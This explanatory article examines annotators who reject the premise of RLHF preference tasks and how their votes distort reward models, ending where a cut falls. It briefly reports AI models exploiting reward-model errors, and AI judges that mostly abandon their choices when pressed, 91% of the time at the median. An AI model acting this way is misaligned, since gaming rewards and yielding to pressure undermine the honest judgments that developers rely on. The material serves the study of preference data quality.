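# Annotators Who Reject the Task in Reward Model Training Data

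## What annotators are asked to do, and what it means to reject the task

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of AI assistants train it on comparisons made by annotators, who are paid or recruited to read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, following written instructions. The developers then use the reward model's scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

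The procedure assumes that annotators accept the task they get, but some do not. They suspect that the company is really testing them, think its definition of "harmless" is wrong, find both responses unacceptable, or believe no machine should answer the question. If they click anyway, their choice goes into the training data with all the others. There is little direct evidence on what happens next, because researchers have mostly studied related groups, such as annotators who contradict themselves and survey respondents who reject a questionnaire's scenario.

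RLHF is now one of several methods used at this stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still revises, lists it alongside instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert says RLHF deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Annotators are also most likely to disagree with their instructions on these matters.

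### From a comparison to a changed assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant based on GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In the published instructions, which come from the final evaluations, OpenAI asked for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and explained each word at some length. Helpfulness included answering the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had worded it badly. Harmlessness included not damaging property or the environment. While collecting the training data, however, OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first. It moved truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness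 only for the final evaluations. Contractors could mark ties, and they could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, drew on a far larger pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators first check the task against a list of flags, including personal data, requests for unsafe content, and medical, legal or financial advice. If any flag applies, the task ends. Otherwise, they rate each response on five axes, such as correctness and clarity, and then choose among seven options. Six range from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. The seventh, "Neither response is valid", is a neither option, which lets the annotator decline to prefer either response. Annotators justify their choice in one or two sentences.

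Next the developer combines the judgments, if there are several. Ouyang and colleagues mostly had one annotator per comparison, for reasons of cost, so they had nothing to combine. Where more than one person judges the same pair, majority vote is standard, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement that also tried training on every individual label. Wang and colleagues followed a pickier rule:

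- They collected three to five judgments and discarded the whole comparison if even one annotator had chosen the neither option.
- They kept the three judgments that agreed best, and discarded the comparison if these still lay more than two points apart.
- They averaged the three and rounded. If the result was zero, they published the comparison but did not train on it.

Suppose five annotators answer −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2, where negative scores favour Response 1. The three scores closest to each other are +1, +2 and +2, and their average rounds to 2, which stands for "Response 2 is better". That label does not show that two annotators preferred Response 1.

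At the end of this stage the developer has a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating this list as ground truth, because people made the judgments under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity.

To turn the list into scores, developers typically take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace back to a statistics paper of 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B. Then

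$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A score gap of 0.405 means a 60% preference, since 1/(1 + e^(−0.405)) = 1/(1 + 0.667) = 0.60.

Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For each comparison, the developer computes the probability that the current scores give to the recorded winner, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the average negative logarithm of that probability small. If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 60 choose A, the average is smallest when the formula gives A a probability of exactly 60%, so the best-fitting gap is again ln(60/40), or 0.405. Adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can only identify differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. The gap between two dreadful responses can therefore be the same as the gap between two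 excellent ones.

In the last step the assistant generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \tau \cdot \text{KL}(\text{new assistant} \parallel \text{starting assistant})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's response probabilities have moved from their starting values, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is necessary because the reward model has errors, and an assistant trained hard to score well can learn to exploit them. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on comparisons, but they still depend on what the annotators clicked.

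Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a particular set of contractors, whose choices reflected the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the work was paid. Because the researchers wrote those instructions, they had also aligned the model to their own preferences.

### Four objects of rejection

Premise rejection is an annotator's refusal to accept something the task takes for granted. An annotator can reject the task's stated purpose, its standard, the pair they are given to compare, or the idea of comparing at all. The examples that follow are invented.

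An annotator may reject the task's stated purpose. For example, she might believe she is helping to improve an assistant until she gets two almost identical recipes for lentil soup. She decides that nobody could care which is better and that "this is really a test of me", so she stops judging the recipes and tries to guess which one a supervisor has marked as correct. Her suspicion can be reasonable. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical survey of the field, lists agreement with the designers' own labels as one of the two main ways to validate annotators' work.

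An annotator who rejects a standard understands it but will not apply it. For example, the instructions might define a harmless response as one that withholds all information about drug doses. A former nurse compares a response that refuses to say how much paracetamol is dangerous with one that gives the figure and a warning. She knows that the refusal fits the definition, but she doesn't accept that it is harmless, because it could kill somebody.

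The nurse can object only because the developer fixed a definition. In an early Anthropic paper that Coyne quotes, Bai and colleagues reported that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Under that arrangement, the nurse would be doing her job. Many projects fall between these two approaches. Coyne complains that an annotator who reads OpenAI's instructions cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own sense of the words or the standards of the community. This seems a little harsh, since definitions take up most of a page of the instructions, but they do not settle whose judgment should decide a hard case. When instructions leave that open, it is difficult to tell whether an annotator rejected the standard or had to guess what it was.

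Suppose a user wants a joke for a colleague's retirement party, and one response mocks the colleague's age while the other mocks her weight. The annotator finds both unacceptable and objects to calling either one better, though he accepts the task's purpose, its standard and the idea of comparing jokes. A tie would not express this objection, since two good responses can also tie. A "neither" option comes closer, but it often covers other cases too. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used human comparisons to audit a model's answers and let annotators choose "Both bad / cannot judge". This label covered wrong answers, malformed answers and items that no one could judge reliably, so it does not distinguish annotators who reject the pair from those who cannot tell which answer is better.

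Finally, an annotator can reject the comparison itself. For example, a user asks the assistant to write the apology he owes his estranged daughter, and both drafts are good. The annotator thinks "no assistant should answer this", because an apology someone else wrote is worthless and a more convincing draft only makes the deception worse. The flags in HelpSteer3-Preference let annotators turn down a comparison, but only for reasons NVIDIA had anticipated, so an annotator who ticks one is still following the instructions. None of the flags fits the apology. The annotator could complain to the anonymous hotline run by Scale AI, which supplied many of the annotators, but she would still have the comparison in front of her.

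### What premise rejection is not

Four other things produce similar data. They are carelessness, having no opinion, disagreement within the accepted task, and deliberate sabotage.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on carelessness and missing opinions. It covers annotators who contradict themselves, not annotators who reject the task. It also uses ratings on a 100-point scale, whereas the reward models above use comparisons. In one dataset, an annotator rated a response that only repeated the prompt at 47 one time and at 1 another, which suggests that they had not read it carefully the first time. Another annotator rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers class this as a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Survey researchers have known for decades that people give such answers to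 be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Inattention does not seem to explain all the contradictions, since they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

The nurse is in neither position. She has read both responses and has a firm opinion, partly about the task itself. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four categories for sorting annotations, none of them for people like her, though they do not claim that the scheme is complete.

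Ordinary disagreement is surprisingly common. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. People can also disagree because they interpret the standard differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, while both believe they are applying the instructions. The nurse knows she is not applying them. Only that knowledge separates rejecting the standard from interpreting it differently, and this is probably the hardest of these distinctions to make in practice.

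A saboteur understands the instructions but does not accept them. He knows which response they favour and picks the other to spoil the reward model. Annotators who reject the task may want the assistant to be good, and may object for that reason. If one of them starts deliberately choosing the worse response as a protest, she has become a saboteur.

### The same click from five people

A user asks for a note that will stop his flatmate from eating his food. Response A claims that the food contains a laxative. Response B threatens to tell the landlord about the flatmate's cat. The instructions are to choose the less harmful response, and the form has two buttons. Five annotators choose A:

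- A student in a hurry always clicks the response on the left.
- A bookkeeper has read both notes and has no view, but cannot go on to the next item without an answer.
- A teacher thinks that a bluff does less harm than a threat. Some of her colleagues think the reverse.
- A man with a grudge against the company considers A the worse note and wants the assistant to write more like it.
- A social worker finds both notes unacceptable and picks the shorter one.

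Each of them records A as the winner and B as the loser, and each record has the same effect on the scores. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model receives only the preference, not the considerations behind it. The next section covers tests that might tell these people apart.

Some developers now collect written reasons as well as clicks. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies how AI agents handle personal information, collected a free-text rationale for each preference and trained one of its reward models on the annotations across the whole training set. Given that option, the social worker could have written that both notes were unacceptable. But a rationale helps only if it gives the annotator's real reason, and an annotator who believes the company is testing her has a motive not to reveal it.

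A developer who suspects that some clicks came from people who reject the task must decide how to handle those clicks. Suppose ten annotators judge the two notes, six choose A, and three of those six, like the social worker, reject the pair. If the developer keeps every judgment, A wins by six to four. If the developer drops the three, B wins by four to three. Counting them at half weight puts A ahead again, 4.5 to 4. Modelling them separately gives one ranking for the three and another for the remaining seven, and somebody must then decide which ranking the assistant will follow. Each of these options, including keeping every judgment, affects whose preferences count.

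## How a rejection shows in the data

The social worker in the flatmate example objected to both notes, but her form had only two buttons, so the developer received an ordinary preference for the shorter note. Another form might have recorded her objection. The table lists five common forms, which developers can combine.

| Answer form | What an annotator who rejects the task can do | What the developer stores |
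|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick a response by any rule she likes | A winner and a loser |
| Tie | Call the responses equal | A tie, or nothing if the developer drops ties |
| Neither option | Decline both responses | A refusal without its cause |
| Skip | Move on | A gap |
| Written reason | State the objection, or make up a reason | A preference with some text attached |

### What each form can record

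When annotators must choose a response, a rejection can only show as a pattern across many choices. A developer can look for an annotator who always picks the shorter response, but one who picks whichever response they find less objectionable leaves no such pattern.

An annotator who objects to both responses can mark a tie, but this often has no effect on the final label. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a set of comparisons for testing reward models that judge answers about images. For general questions, three annotators said whether the first response was better than the second, worse, or about equal. The researchers dropped a pair if all three answers differed or if most were ties. If the man who objected to both retirement jokes marked a tie under this rule and the other two annotators preferred the joke about age, that joke would win. If one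 of them also marked a tie, the pair would be dropped. The dataset would not contain his objection in either case.

A neither option would record that he declined both jokes, unless the developer discards such comparisons, as NVIDIA did.

Skips are hard to interpret. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues paid 300 people to judge ten pairs each. The text stayed blurred until the cursor passed over it, which let the researchers estimate what each person had read. In 1.9% of trials, participants uncovered less than a tenth of the words. The researchers removed these trials and suggested that some people had moved on by accident and the software did not let them go back. That is plausible, but an annotator who reads the first line of the request for an apology to an estranged daughter and wants nothing to do with it would leave much the same record.

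The participants also gave a reason for each choice, from a list of five: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. For someone who rejected the comparison, the closest option was "other". A free-text box lets annotators explain a rejection, but people don't always describe their own choices accurately. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then justified each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the response they had turned down, labelled as the one they had selected. They failed to detect the switch in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

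Wu studied ordinary annotators judging unfamiliar text, but annotators who object firmly may be more likely to notice when their answers are switched. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, participants missed 87% of switches when choosing between faces, but only half to two thirds when stating moral attitudes. A written objection is therefore probably better evidence than a written reason for preferring one soup recipe to another, although Wu's experiment did not test this.

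### Experiments that add a way out

Research on self-driving cars shows how a forced choice can hide a participant's rejection of the question. The Moral Machine website collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people about accidents in which a car must kill one group or another. "The Moral Machine Experiment" infers from these decisions that people prefer, among other things, to save women over men and high-status people over low-status people. The participants were not annotators, but some of them, like the nurse, may have had to answer under a standard they rejected, namely that a car should take sex or status into account.

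In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether people in the United States and Britain would still favor one group over another if they could choose to treat both equally. After excluding 647 people who failed attention checks, they randomly assigned 1,129 to a forced choice, such as whether to program cars to kill men and save women or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the forced group, 87.7% chose to save women. In the other group, 97.9% chose equal treatment. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give saving women a score advantage of ln(0.877/0.123), or about 1.96, even though almost nobody chose to save women when they could choose equal treatment.

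Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, defended the Moral Machine, which they had built. They pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. Fewer people would choose equal treatment if it were described, just as accurately, as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study with 843 participants, where the third option mentioned killing. On half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. On gender, 92.6% still chose equality, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. The rejection of gender as a standard therefore looks robust, while some of the other results depend a good deal on wording.

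Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature, and put a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. On this page, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status. For status, this contradicted the forced choices, which had favoured high-status people. For age, users still clearly favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen to treat children and elderly people equally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

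Another argument in the reply also applies to annotation. The Moral Machine's accidents differed in several ways at once, so a participant who thought age should not count could decide by the number of lives instead. If enough people had done this, age would have shown no effect. But Awad and colleagues concede that participants could not say outright that a feature should not count. AI responses also differ in many ways at once, so an annotator who rejects the instructions on tone can judge by accuracy instead, and her rejection will then look like indifference to tone.

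Even when many people choose a third option, it can be unclear what they want. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" could mean choosing at random, alternating between victims, or letting the car stay on course. They offered participants each of these in turn and found staying on course the most attractive. Similarly, a click on "neither" shows that an annotator declined both responses, but not whether she would have preferred a better response, a refusal, or no answer from a machine at all.

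Survey researchers have studied a related way to opt out, the "don't know" or "no opinion" option, and are less enthusiastic about it. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys. The option appealed most to people with the least education, those who put little effort into answering, and those who answered secretly instead of aloud. People also chose it more often on later questions. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time or worse on the study's other measure of quality. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may lose some meaningful opinions. This became the conventional wisdom, according to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), which argues for reassessing it.

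The two lines of research are compatible. Many of Bigman and Gray's participants held a view that the forced choice excluded, while the survey researchers were mainly concerned with people who had no view or did not want to work one out. A "neither" option would attract both groups, but the pattern of its use might help to tell them apart. Annotators who choose it mostly late in a session are probably tired. If careful readers use it mostly on requests for personal apologies, they probably object to something about those requests.

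### AI agents that never chose "neither"

AI models increasingly make comparisons in place of people, and they may differ from people in how they use an option to decline. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in Britain to build AI agents that would answer questions about household energy as those people would. Each person filled in a survey, corrected a description of themselves that GPT-5 had written from it, and tested their agent in an interview scheduled for an hour. The person and the agent then separately answered new questions, such as whether to slow electric car charging when little renewable power is available.

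The people sometimes neither supported nor opposed a proposal, while their agents always took a side and gave more "strong" answers. In the car-charging scenario, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the proposal and the agent supported it.

Fell warns that these numbers illustrate a pattern in one small sample and cannot show how common it is. All the agents also ran on the same model. And "neither" was a neutral answer here, so a participant who chose it may not have rejected anything. The explanations are more relevant to premise rejection. In two cases, the agent's answer turned a participant's reluctance into conditional approval. One participant described her view of services that cap a household's power as a "50/50 grey area", while her agent answered that they should be allowed if the terms were clear. Another participant opposed a proposal because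 a sick child might be left in the cold, while the agent supported it and asked for safeguards.

The participants did not see how their agents had done on the new questions, and ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell suggests that developers train models to avoid indecisive answers because people find such answers unhelpful. If that is right, a developer who replaces annotators with an AI model may find that the model almost never chooses "neither" and conclude that the comparisons are fine. The developer could check this by giving the model comparisons that several people had declined and counting how often it declines them too.

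Even when an AI model does object, it may later drop the objection. Wu had fifteen models judge pairs of responses and then told them, incorrectly, that they had picked the other response. Nine of them corrected the mistake almost every time. But when Wu described their choices correctly and pressed them to change them, the median model of the thirteen with usable results switched 91.4% of the time. None of the fifteen is a leading model today, so the figure may be out of date. It still suggests that follow-up questions carrying any pressure can make a model drop its objection.

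### Testing whether answers are consistent

A developer can also look for problems in judgments that annotators have already made. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests, all based on the idea that a genuine preference should survive changes that do not matter:

- **Repeated items.** The annotator judges the same prompt and response again at another time. A large change suggests a non-attitude.
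- **Reworded items.** The annotator judges a prompt with the same meaning in different words. A large change suggests that she formed her opinion on the spot from whatever stood out.
- **Changed order.** The two responses swap places. If her preference changes with them, she was responding to position.
- **Cross-item checks.** The annotator judges several items that involve the same value, such as privacy, and the developer checks whether she takes a steady position.

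The researchers used the results to sort answers into four types and treated each type differently. They also classified 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different ratings to identical text.

| Response type | What lies behind the answer | Proposed treatment | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Exclude it or count it less | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot, which shifts with context | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
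| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task or of attention to it | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | Train on it | 1 |

One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The only genuine preference came from someone who gave ratings of 63 and 85 to an AI response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

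The 57% share of non-attitudes comes from only 44 cases. If these were a random sample, the share among all such contradictions could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The cases also all come from one dataset, and the researchers included only ratings that differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The 57% is therefore a share of contradictions, and most annotations may be nothing like them.

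The researchers searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, to see how often the ratings contradicted each other. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%). These contradictions came from ordinary annotators, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the task.

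Both percentages have limitations. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator should have rated them differently. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a more technical version of the same request.

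The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. Even if every consistent pair differed by almost 15 points, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by nearly 59 on average to produce that figure, but the 44 with identical text differed by only 35. One of the published numbers may cover a different set of pairs.

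*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on repeated items because the repetition was planned. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82. The researchers repeated six of the choices, changing only the order of the patients and their features. In the second study, participants gave the same answer about 99% of the time on the easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial cases, across both studies, they departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. They were less consistent on choices they found difficult, so a changed answer can come from someone who cares a great deal and is torn.

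### The annotator who passes every test

The nurse would pass all four tests. If she saw the paracetamol question again next week, reworded, or with the responses swapped, she would still prefer the response that states the dangerous dose, and she would do the same for a question about sleeping tablets. Her preference therefore counts as genuine under these tests, and the proposal is to train on it. The tests do not detect that she has set aside the definition of "harmless" that the developer thinks it is measuring.

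Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their tests, which cannot detect an annotator who consistently applies her own interpretation of "helpful". They recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups. One such comparison, differential item functioning, identifies questions that two groups answer differently despite being alike on what the questions are meant to measure. It might show that nurses judge questions about doses differently from other annotators. But it could not show whether the nurses had misread the definition or refused to apply it, since both produce the same answers.

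Other annotators who reject the task would fail some tests and be mislabeled. The woman who tries to guess which lentil soup recipe her supervisor marked as correct may well guess differently next time. Ghafouri and colleagues would probably classify her answers as non-attitudes and exclude them or count them less, even though she has a clear opinion about the task. They separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by content, and there is little to prefer between two almost identical recipes. An annotator who objects to a pair and always clicks on the left would fail the order test, but one who always picks the shorter response, as the social worker did, would pass it.

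To find a rejection, then, the developer has to ask for reasons. Asking everybody about everything would be expensive, but a developer could start with clicks that go against the instructions. Here is how that might work for the nurse:

1. **Did she read both responses?** Reading times or cursor movements can answer this. If she had not, her click would be poor evidence of any view. She had.
2. **Does she choose the same response again?** A few days later the developer shows her the item with the responses swapped and the question reworded. A different choice would suggest a weak preference or none. She picks the dose again.
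3. **Does she choose the same way on related items?** If she followed the definition when the question was about sleeping tablets, the first choice might have been a slip. She prefers the informative response there too.
4. **What do the instructions count as harmless?** If she gave her own definition here, she would have misread the instructions, and the developer should make them clearer. She correctly answers that a harmless response withholds all information about doses.
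5. **Why did she choose the other response?** She says that withholding the dose could kill somebody. This is a rejection of the standard, and the developer stores it with her click and the definition in force at the time.

The fourth question should come before the fifth, because an annotator who has just defended her choice may describe the instructions in a way that fits it. The developer should also ask the last two questions of some people who failed the earlier steps, or it will miss the woman with the soup recipes. Survey researchers ask similar follow-up questions of people who refuse to put a price on a public good.

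Even with more questions, the procedure could not rule out a saboteur who knows the definition and claims to have a principled objection to it, because the developer has only his word. Wu's results are another reason for caution, since people readily explain choices they did not make. An annotator's reason deserves more trust if she gives it before seeing any follow-up and repeats it on a different item than if she gives it because a form requires one.

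### Repairing the task

A developer that knows why annotators object may be able to change the task instead of the data. Yasunaga and colleagues ran several pilots before the main annotation of Multimodal RewardBench. Some annotators were marking responses down over questions that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in a photograph was water or oil. They rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, which they defined as serious mistakes in image recognition, reasoning or factual knowledge.

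All three annotators agreed on whether a response was correct in 75% of cases, up from 61%. Agreement between any two annotators rose from 74% to 83%. These figures are higher because one of the three pairs still agrees when the annotators split two to one. On which response was better, the rate of what the researchers call "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. The researchers credit the new instructions but do not report a controlled comparison, so practice or easier items could also have contributed.

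There is no sign that the annotators in these pilots rejected the task. They seem to have disagreed about how strict to be, which the instructions did not specify. Clearer instructions are a good remedy for that, but they would not have changed the nurse's choice, because she already understood the definition. A different definition might change it, such as one that allows a dose with a warning. A developer that reads her reason can decide whether to adopt such a definition, while one that looks only at agreement may keep clarifying the existing rule to no effect.

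Higher agreement can also hide objections. The revised instructions told annotators which kinds of problem to ignore, which was sensible for water and oil. Instructions that told the nurse to ignore the consequences of withholding a dose might raise agreement just as much, because she would give up and follow the definition while still objecting to it. A developer should therefore keep asking annotators for their reasons after the revision and count objections separately from disagreements.

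### Why annotators may keep quiet

All of this depends on annotators being willing to say that they object, and the way they find and keep work discourages them from doing so. On crowdsourcing platforms, researchers can reject a submission, which lowers the worker's approval rating, and many studies admit only workers with high ratings. De Langis and colleagues required at least 95%, and Boerstler and colleagues required 98% and at least 50 earlier submissions. A worker with exactly 50 submissions drops below 98% at the second rejection. She can't know whether the next researcher will treat "neither" as an honest answer or as a refusal to work, so choosing one of the responses is safer.

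If people who object openly do have more of their work rejected, such thresholds will also exclude some of them before the study begins. Hiring annotators for agreeing with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could also exclude them.

Pay may matter too. De Langis and colleagues paid a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so annotators earned nothing extra for writing a careful objection. Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour, and some raised so many fine points that the researchers told them to focus on major ones. The two groups also differed in expertise and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

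These facts show that annotators have an incentive to stay silent, but not how many respond to it. Wu's experiment hints that some do. Nine participants described the switched responses in a questionnaire at the end, though they had not objected to any switch while working. Some may have realised only afterwards, but others may have noticed at the time and carried on, as people tend to do when they are being paid and the page displays a response as their choice. Krosnick and colleagues' finding about secret answers also hints at this, since people were more willing to decline a question when they did not have to do it aloud.

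A developer could test whether annotators withhold objections by promising a randomly chosen half of them that it will pay for every comparison they decline and never reject their work for declining. If that half used the neither option more often than the other half, and gave reasons that matched the prompts, the difference would roughly measure how many objections the other half withheld.

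## What the votes of rejecting annotators do to the learned reward

If a form gives annotators no way to object to the task, or the developer misses their objections, their votes stay in the training data. No published experiment seems to have measured what this does to a reward model, so this section starts with an invented example. Its figures, and all other calculations here not attributed to a named author, are arithmetic from the Bradley-Terry formula.

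### One comparison and 100 annotators

Suppose the father who wants an apology written to his estranged daughter gets two drafts, a warm one (A) and a plain one (B). Of 100 annotators, 80 accept the task and 60% of them prefer A, so A leads by 48 votes to 32. The other 20 think no assistant should write the apology, but they have to choose a draft on the form anyway.

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 20 of them reject the task and click at random. If 48 of the other 80 choose A, the random clicks add about ten more votes, giving A 58 out of 100. A still leads, but the best-fitting score gap falls from ln(48/32), or 0.405, for the 80 alone to ln(58/42), or 0.323, for all 100.

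Now suppose all 20 choose B, because a less convincing draft deceives the daughter less. A gets 48 votes and the gap is ln(48/52), or −0.080. The reward model favours the plain draft, although most of the annotators who accepted the task preferred the warm one.

For the general case, let e be the share of annotators who reject the task, p the share of the others who prefer A, and q the chance that someone who rejects the task clicks A. The share of votes for A is

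$$s = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

With e = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the result depends entirely on q:

| What the 20 do | Votes for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 68 | 0.754 |
| Click at random | 58 | 0.323 |
| Reverse their own preferences, which split 60 to 40 like everyone else's | 56 | 0.241 |
| All choose B | 48 | −0.080 |

The third row describes saboteurs. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) discusses a model of this kind, in which some annotators follow the reward and others follow its negative. Saboteurs do less damage here than the 20 annotators who all choose B, because 40% of the saboteurs prefer B and therefore click A.

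The order flips when s falls below 0.5. If p is above 0.5 and q below it, rearranging the formula gives

$$e > \frac{p - 0.5}{p - q}$$

When everyone who rejects the task chooses B, q is zero and the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Seventeen such annotators out of 100 are therefore enough to flip the order, provided the other 83 still split 60 to 40. If those who reject the task choose B only three times in four, the threshold rises to 29%. Saboteurs would have to be a majority, and annotators who click at random cannot be expected to flip the order however many there are. The threshold depends just as much on the size of the other annotators' lead. If they split 52 to 48, it is enough for 4% of all annotators to always choose B, while at 90 to 10 it takes more than 44%.

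The share e is defined for a single comparison and can vary between comparisons, since an annotator who objects to machine-written apologies may still be willing to compare recipes. If 2% of all judgments come from people rejecting the task, but those judgments all fall on a tenth of the comparisons, then e is 20% on that tenth and zero elsewhere. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data generally clusters in this way, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Its noise estimates for public datasets range from minor discrepancies to nearly 50%, but they cover every kind of noise, so they don't show how much comes from rejection.

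### Evidence from corrupted labels

Researchers have approximated the random case by deliberately corrupting labels. A random click picks the less preferred response half the time, so making 20% of clicks random has the same average effect as swapping the winner and loser in 10% of comparisons. Both change a response's probability of winning from p to 0.8p + 0.1.

Wu made such swaps in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. Swapping 10% of the labels, which corresponds to 20% random clicks, lowered the reward model's accuracy (how often it scored the preferred response higher) by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer who monitors accuracy would therefore probably not notice if a fifth of the annotators were clicking at random. With 30% swapped, or 60% random clicks, the smaller of the models still got more than 61% of pairs right, and it fell to chance only at 50% swapped.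 The average score gap kept shrinking as more labels were swapped, which matches the calculation that random clicks narrow the gap without changing the order.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness for reward models trained on graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Randomising a quarter of the labels lowered the average score on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804, and randomising half lowered it to 0.757. Scores fell less on safety comparisons than on reasoning tasks. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that swapping labels did not affect performance below a threshold.

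These results are reassuring about annotators who give up and click anything, because random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset. The results are much less reassuring about the 20 who all choose the plain draft, since their errors all favor the same kind of draft.

The last stage of training also affects how much a changed gap matters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that this stage can magnify small errors in the scores. Under ideal conditions, it multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score and τ is the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose the two drafts are the only possible responses and are equally likely at the start, and τ is 0.1. With the original gap of 0.405, the trained assistant writes the warm draft 98% of the time. If the 20 rejecting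 annotators click at random, this falls to 96%. If they all choose B, it falls to 31%, so a 52–48 vote for the plain draft becomes a 69–31 split in what the assistant writes.

### How objections spread to other prompts

In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a reward model scores a response by computing a weighted sum of its features, using the same weights for every prompt. Training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses being compared. Because the weights are shared, the model can score responses that nobody has judged, but an annotator's objection to one kind of request can also change the scores of responses to another.

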